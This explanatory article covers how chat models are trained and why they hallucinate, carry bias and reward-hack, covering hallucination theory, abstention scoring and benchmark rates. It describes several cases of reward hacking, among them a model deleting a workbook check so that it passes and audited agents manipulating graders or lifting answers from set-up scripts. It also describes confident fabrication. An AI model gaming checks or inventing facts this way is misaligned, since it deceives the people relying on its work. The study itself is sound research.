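# Hallucination, bias and reward hacking in language models used for professional work

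## How chat models are trained and what the three failures are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Lawyers, doctors, recruiters, programmers and consultants use them to draft memos, summarise records, rank applications and write code. Researchers have documented three ways the results go wrong: hallucination, bias and reward hacking.

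A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, an employee might ask for a memo on notice periods and get one that cites an appeal ruling by name, year and page number. The citation is formatted correctly and the ruling fits the argument, but no court issued it. A hallucination that invents a specific item like this, such as a court case, a quotation, a test result or a dose, is called a fabrication.

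Bias is a systematic difference in output that correlates with something irrelevant to the task. For example, a recruiter might submit the same CV under two names and find that the model ranks one copy above the other. A single result like that could be chance, but if the copies with one group's names consistently rank higher across hundreds of pairs, the ranking is biased.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by means that do not serve its purpose. For example, a budget workbook contains a check that turns red when the regional totals do not add up to the company total. Someone asks the model to get the workbook to pass, and the model deletes the check, which removes the warning but leaves the totals wrong. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, counts weakening a grader or fabricating evidence of completion as reward hacking, but excludes ordinary errors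 and unfinished work unless they serve to influence the evaluation. By this definition, a wrong formula in the workbook would be an ordinary error.

The word "hallucination" has many critics. In people it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw called the term's popularity "appalling" because it treats software as a person and makes errors sound like quirks. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented material. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech made without concern for whether it is true. "Hallucination" remains in common use, and the Cambridge dictionary added its AI sense in 2023.

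### Pretraining

Developers build a chat model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, a program feeds the model text from a very large corpus of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

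Pretraining takes most of the computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model was initially pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. That run and its extensions took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence team behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a more recent family of open models, reports that most of a model's knowledge also comes from pretraining.

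Hallucination can enter at this point, because the model is trained to predict likely text, which is not always true. After the words "as the Court of Appeal held in", text that looks like a case name is likely, whether or not the corpus contained a case on the point. Bias can enter in the same way. If most surgeons in the corpus are men, "he" becomes the likelier pronoun after "the surgeon", and predicting it improves the model's score. Reward hacking is almost impossible at this point, because the model takes no actions and its score depends only on text that already exists.

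### Examples, comparisons and the reward model

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and OpenAI then used the same methods, with small changes in data collection, for ChatGPT.

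The later phase, post-training, now usually combines several methods. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that worked examples teach the model form, preference tuning teaches it taste by using a learned judge to score its answers, and tasks whose answers are checked by a program teach it judgement.

For the examples, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. The resulting set covered about 13,000 prompts, tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, and the model learned to imitate it. This step is a second source of hallucination, as OpenAI (2022) pointed out on the page that introduced ChatGPT. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but contractors write from what they know themselves. If a contractor knows the date of a treaty and states it without hedging, a model that never learned the date can still learn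 to answer without hedging.

The contractors also ranked several outputs from best to worst for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any human ratings, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely.

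The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But it did not significantly improve on GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. Evidently, much of the bias from pretraining can survive this kind of post-training. Post-training can also add bias because, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

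Developers have since varied this method. Ettinger and colleagues skipped the separate reward model and trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), kept the reward model but trained it on 66,000 pairs judged by another language model. Model judges have their own biases, so DeepSeek queried its judge four times about each pair and shuffled which answer came first to reduce the influence of position. It also kept preferred and rejected answers to comparable lengths so that the reward model would not simply learn to give higher scores to answers of a particular length.

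### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, which is an answer that helps the user. The popular version of Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen to proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

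The number of cars each person at a dealership sells is a decent sign of who is good at the job. But suppose the owner ties pay to that number, and staff start selling cars at a loss. The count goes up while the profit goes down. Before the bonus, the count was informative only because staff ordinarily raised it by selling well.

Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on a reward model, automatically and at scale. Some answers score well because they are good and others because the reward model misjudges them, and training makes both kinds more likely. Reward hacking can therefore begin as soon as a score steers training. DeepSeek's researchers documented a case in which the score from their helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the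 1,700 steps of their final reinforcement learning stage.

### Tasks that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the learned judge with a program. A rule compares the final answer with the known solution, or a computer runs the code against a set of tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, calls this *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)

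's second paradigm, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and describes it as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the arithmetic. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

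If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero with this method and without any human-written examples, and the model's score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

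DeepSeek chose rules over a learned judge for reasoning tasks because it had found learned judges open to reward hacking in large training runs. But a program that checks answers is still a proxy for good work. Flattery and padding don't affect software test results, but the tests cover only what their author thought to cover. Code that passes by recognising the test inputs gets the same +1.73 as code that works. An honest "I don't know" gets the same −0.58 as a wrong answer, which favours guessing. Bias can survive this stage because the reward for a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how the model treats names on a CV.

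Much professional work, such as writing reports and analyses, has no answer key. Developers have therefore extended training to what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls semi-verifiable tasks, where a grader scores the answer against a written rubric. Training then depends again on a judge with preferences and blind spots.

The same kind of training also produces agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers trained separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions with abstention (declining to answer when appropriate). Each expert interacted with a search engine, a simulated user or a similar environment, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the experts into one model.

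An agent can change its surroundings, so it has more ways to satisfy a check than a chat assistant does. When the K2 team audited 500 passing attempts by the finished model on a test of command-line tasks, a judge model flagged 24 of them, or 4.8%, as reward hacking. In most of these, the agent had found the answer or solution already available, for instance in a set-up script. In two, it had manipulated the grading itself, as in the example of the deleted spreadsheet check. The figure depends on how the judge model interpreted each session, and the 24 cases came from only 10 of the 89 tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often the same model would do this in an office.

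### What OpenAI listed at the launch of ChatGPT

The companies already knew about all three failures. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it published a short list of limitations that included all three in some form, though it didn't use the terms "hallucination" or "reward hacking".

The first failure on the list is answers that sound plausible but are incorrect or nonsensical. OpenAI said this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to score answers against, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It also cited the mismatch between what the model knows and what the trainer knows. Tasks with checkable answers have since provided a source of truth for mathematics and code, but not for whether a legal memo describes the law correctly.

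OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes "exhibit biased behavior" but did not explain where the bias came from.

The third item was verbosity, which OpenAI traced to "biases in the training data" and over-optimisation. Here, "biases" refers to the trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, not to prejudice in text from the web. The reward model learned that preference, and reinforcement learning then pushed it further than users wanted. This is a mild case of reward hacking, and it has the same cause as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

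In 2022, the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected mostly asked for a single piece of text that the user could read in a few minutes. Professionals now also give agents whole jobs that run for hours. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests such agents on software work, needed another model's help to audit sessions of a million tokens.

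## Why models invent facts instead of saying they do not know

A model can invent a fact even when it has the option of saying it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

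A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining produces a model that invents facts it had no way to learn, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, they say, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

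### From writing to judging

In the mathematical part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether an existing statement is valid. They show that a model that would do badly at judging statements must also make errors when it writes them.

The analysis divides all plausible texts into two sets. V contains the valid texts, including "I don't know", and E contains the errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. The analysis assumes that the corpus contains no text from E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

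Next they turn the model into a judge. Half the texts to be judged are valid ones drawn from the training distribution. The other half are errors picked at random, each as likely as any other. The judge labels a text valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". For any model and any error-free training distribution,

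err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbol δ stands for a gap in calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can go wrong. It may accept an error because the model generates that error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each error makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so the model generates an accepted error with at least twice the probability it has in the test. The judge may also reject a valid text because the model gave it a low probability. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Little of that total can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets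 at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

For example, a person who never appears in the corpus has 365 possible birthdays, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. That is right for all the errors but wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

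The model in this example is right to spread its probabilities evenly over the year. But the user sees only the one date that the program drew from them, stated like any other fact, with no sign of uncertainty.

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows for this because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in the corpus, which makes δ so large that the bound no longer implies any errors. Pretraining should keep δ small, however. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one constant and rescaling would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining tends to make such improvements. OpenAI's measurements fit this, since the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language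 Models Hallucinate*, pointed out that post-training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn them from examples and apply them to new sentences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses pet photographs to show where this kind of learning fails. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it will always make mistakes if it has to label each photograph with the pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

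For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound on the error rate. They call a question a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the training data, and they define the singleton rate as the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. Ignoring some small corrections, a calibrated pretrained model has an error rate at least as high as the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

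The share of facts that appear only once in the training corpus estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the corpus never contained. This share matters even though a model could memorise the facts it saw once. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is then about 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Training does not help with facts missing from the corpus, and in their proof Kalai and colleagues treat the true answers to such questions as if someone had picked them at random after training ended.

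The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N is a margin for chance, which is large for small corpora. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises everything it has seen, guesses evenly about the rest, and has an error rate of almost exactly sr.

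In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate in controlled simulations and counted the errors. Hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from near zero as the share of "monofacts", or facts seen once, increased. They then deliberately disturbed the calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as expected if δ can substitute for errors. Because these were simulations in a defined setting, they support the theorem's logic more than they predict the error rate of any commercial model.

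The theory helps explain why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. They do worse on details from obituaries or the minutes of town meetings, which may have appeared once or never. The theory has more trouble explaining invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Publications tend to turn up repeatedly on home pages, on CVs and in other people's bibliographies, so their singleton rate (the share that appear only once) should be low.

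Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that a neural network stores such records poorly compared with a database. Letter counting shows more clearly how a model can be poorly suited to a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the fragments D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably counts correctly.

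### Why later training does not cure it

Post-training removes many of a pretrained model's errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories it picked up from the web. It could also teach the model to say when it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers evaluate models gives them little reason to do much of this.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Any guess that could be right, however unlikely, scores better on average than abstaining.

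The researchers checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some invented content can earn 5 or 6.

The remedy is old, and some school and university entrance exams have used it for years: take off points for wrong answers. If an error costs L points and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

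p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. A guess with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold, t. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, and a guess at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain.

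| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Value of a guess at 30% confidence | Value of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. By its own formula the penalty is 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is being used. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model that it loses 3 points for a wrong answer. The model can then use the penalty to decide whether to guess, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

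### The experiment with stated scoring rules

The researchers asked whether a simple way of reducing hallucinations would raise or lower a model's score, to see how scoring affects the case for a safer model. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the user gets "I don't know". This should work because a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, while an invented detail, such as a date, is likely to change between attempts.

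They tried this on four leading models of early 2026 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average score without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Errors cost 0, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 0, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
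|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When errors carry no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and the check lowered it for all four models. But the check also lowered their error rates (the second column minus the third), from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it cut GPT-5's errors by two thirds.

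Once the question stated the rule, the check helped every model at every penalty. At zero penalty, however, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small accuracy gains in the fourth column come from that choice, since abstaining cannot raise accuracy.

Penalizing errors also made the original check worthwhile even when the question didn't mention the penalty, as the third column shows. Stating the penalty also changed the models' own behaviour. Without any check, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't adjust nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326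 questions.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. When the question included no scoring rule, two smaller OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, answered 20.6% and 16.0% of SimpleQA correctly. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the time, compared with 2.6% for o4-mini. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

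The same figures give a rough idea of what the abstentions were worth. When GPT-5-mini gave up about 62 percentage points of abstentions, it gained about 6 points of correct answers and 56 points of wrong ones. So fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been holding back were right. For someone who has to check each answer by hand, that is a good trade. (Hallucination rates for current models, with and without retrieval, are the subject of the next section.)

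### What happens inside the model

If one added instruction can cut the share of questions a model declines from 63% to almost none, something inside the model must control whether it declines. Researchers have looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate, smaller networks that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of components called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

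*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes features that respond to whether the model recognises the person, film or other entity in a question. Strengthening or weakening these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the features using autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently adapted an existing recognition mechanism to control when the model refuses.

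*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, an internal pathway leads the model to respond that it can't answer. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and the model answers. This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so the model produces an answer anyway.

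This suggests that models are especially likely to invent facts when asked for an obscure detail about a well-known name. A model that would decline to summarise an unknown academic's work might still attribute the wrong paper to a famous academic.

Unlike models that refuse by default, Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba small enough to run on a laptop, answers by default and refuses only in exceptional cases. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to the model. It answered 30% correctly, got 51% wrong and refused 19%. All 147 refusals concerned events after the end of its training data, typically in questions that named a recent year. On obscure older facts, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the best actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony.

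Kazei also found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and pushed the model along it just before the first word of the reply. A strong push towards refusal made nearly all of 30 wrong answers begin with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but only about 30% became real refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. A push the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers almost untouched. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens, but has little effect on whether the model has the fact.

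A search of 32,768 features in a small language model found none that marks invented answers in general. This model seems to invent answers through the same process it uses for ordinary answers, but without the relevant fact. That would make inventions hard to detect from the model's internal activity, although a search with one autoencoder on one small model can't rule out a signal elsewhere.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

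The theorems do not prove that hallucination can never be cured. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues answered earlier claims that it is inevitable by arguing that this is true only of pretrained models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala likewise said that post-training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) later argued that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which scoring and training then make worse.

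The counterexample is sound, but the program would not be useful enough to sell. Other theoretical work cited in the preprint has found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce much of the valid text. Developers therefore have to weigh the false answers they remove against the useful answers they lose. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check reduced GPT-5's correct answers by about 7 percentage points and its errors by about 30.

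*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards can change the style of its output but not the need to produce some. A model does always produce something, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the instructions changed, which is hard to dismiss as a matter of style. The objection is stronger as a warning that the words "I don't know" needn't reflect what the model can recall. Qwen3-1.7B produced them in response to recent dates but not obscure facts.

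### How far the theory reaches

Other objections concern simplifications in the mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that can occur in the source documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would then count as a hallucination. The *Nature* version avoids this by separating valid texts from errors at the start, but it does not specify who decides which texts are valid.

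The result about singletons also assumes that answers are independent of one another and all equally likely beforehand. Real facts usually follow some pattern. A first name gives some clue to a person's decade of birth, and a court's name narrows down which judges could have heard a case. Such clues should help a model guess better than the theorem implies. They may also make its wrong guesses more believable, which matters more to a professional reader than the error rate.

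The theory also weights all errors equally, so a report with one wrong middle initial counts as much as a report with ten invented court cases. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that "correct", "wrong" and "don't know" leave out much of what a careful person does when unsure, such as hedging, omitting a doubtful detail or asking what the question meant. The answer "sometime in autumn" gives the user useful information, but a test that requires an exact date would probably mark it wrong.

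The argument is weakest where it connects test scores to training. Leaderboards don't adjust a model's parameters, and OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues say that scores still guide developers' choices of data, methods and which model to release. That is plausible, but they did not train any models or track any developer's decisions in their experiment. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because the model scored lower than o4-mini on plain accuracy.

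Reinforcement learning on checkable questions can encourage guessing more directly than leaderboards do, because it adjusts the model itself and, as described earlier, can reward an abstention no better than a mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that a reward model which favours long, confident answers will push a language model towards detailed fabrication. Because both could encourage guessing even without public leaderboards, changing the leaderboards alone might not be enough.

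### Training models to abstain

If the reward is part of the problem, developers can change it. Vempala proposes giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. DeepSeek's advantage formula from the previous section shows the effect.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, of which 4 are correct, 8 are wrong and 4 are abstentions. Training scores each answer by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, abstentions and wrong answers both score −0.58. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average reward falls to −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. A correct answer then scores +1.51, an abstention +0.30 and a wrong answer −0.90, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. If 10 of the 12 attempts to answer had been correct, the average reward would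 be positive and abstentions would score below zero, so training would push the model to answer. With a penalty of 1, the switch comes when half the attempts are correct.

This works only if the model already abstains sometimes. If none of the 16 answers is an abstention, the reward has nothing to strengthen. Developers can first teach the model to abstain with worked examples. Kazei recounts that during Llama 3's post-training, Meta looked for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and created refusals for it to learn from. The choice of examples matters. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on information new to the model could lower hallucination at first and raise it later.

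Kazei's comparison gives some evidence that such training lasts. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B each answered 30% to 32% of his questions correctly. But on questions about recent events, Llama refused 97.5% of those it didn't answer correctly, Qwen only about a third, and Gemma somewhere in between. Llama's internal activity also predicted much better whether its answer would be right. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, using internal activity improved predictions by 25 percentage points over using the question's wording alone, compared with 4 points for Qwen. The improvement was only 6 points for a Qwen model more than twice the size, so size doesn't explain the gap.

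The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no training stage like Llama's, and Kazei suspects that this is the reason. Comparing the three models can't confirm it, because they come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Retraining one model with and without the stage would settle the question.

Newer work builds uncertainty into reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about their own uncertainty. As described earlier, *K2-Horizon*'s developers trained a separate expert partly for abstention. All such training should aim for what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration: at any stated threshold, the model answers if its chance of being right is above it and abstains otherwise.

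That is a stricter goal than attaching accurate confidence figures to answers. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it still gives its user false statements. The stricter goal is also easier to audit, because an evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and compare how often the model answers and how often it is wrong.

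A model that abstains also withholds some answers it would have got right. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was about 6 points lower when it could abstain than when it had to guess. Users also don't normally say how confident the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that a test without a stated scoring rule is closer to ordinary use, where a lawyer who asks for a precedent doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong one. The model then has to infer from the request how much a mistake would matter.

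## How often models hallucinate, with and without sources

Published hallucination rates for language models range from about 1% to more than 90%. Part of that range reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from testers dividing the number of errors by different totals.

The SimpleQA experiment in the previous section shows how much the choice of denominator can change a hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to similar shares of all the questions, about 28% and 30%. But the questions Gemini did not answer correctly made up only 29% of the total, compared with 63% for Claude. Wrong answers accounted for more than 90% of that group for Gemini and just under half for Claude. The rate across all questions is how often a user can expect a false answer, while the rate within the smaller group is how often the model gives a false answer when it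 lacks the fact.

### The arithmetic of AA-Omniscience

Many of the rates quoted for new models in 2026 use the second count. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the team kept those that were hard for leading models. For one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

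The model has no search tool, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of replies in these four groups,

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

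Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, which means that out of every 100 questions it got 57 right and 37 wrong. The other 6 were abstentions or partially correct answers. Its hallucination rate was 86%, because that rate counts only the 43 questions it didn't get right, and it answered 37 of those incorrectly. But of the 94 or more questions it attempted, it got a little under 40% wrong.

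Even 40% overstates what most users would see, because the team had filtered out the easy questions. The index deducts one point for an error and nothing for abstaining, so a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

### Whether rates have fallen since 2025

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions for version 1.1. It dropped questions that models had mastered or that were already public, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the revised set, so a higher score on it is unlikely to come from easier questions. The table gives results for both versions. The last column and the hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the formulas above.

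| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | original | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | original | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | revised | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | revised | below 79% | 59% | 12% or more |
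| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | revised | about 66% at most | 4% | under 4% |

The share of all questions that models answer wrongly has fallen from 49% for GPT-5 in November 2025 to about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later, mostly because models now answer more questions correctly. Their behavior on questions they can't answer correctly has changed much less consistently.

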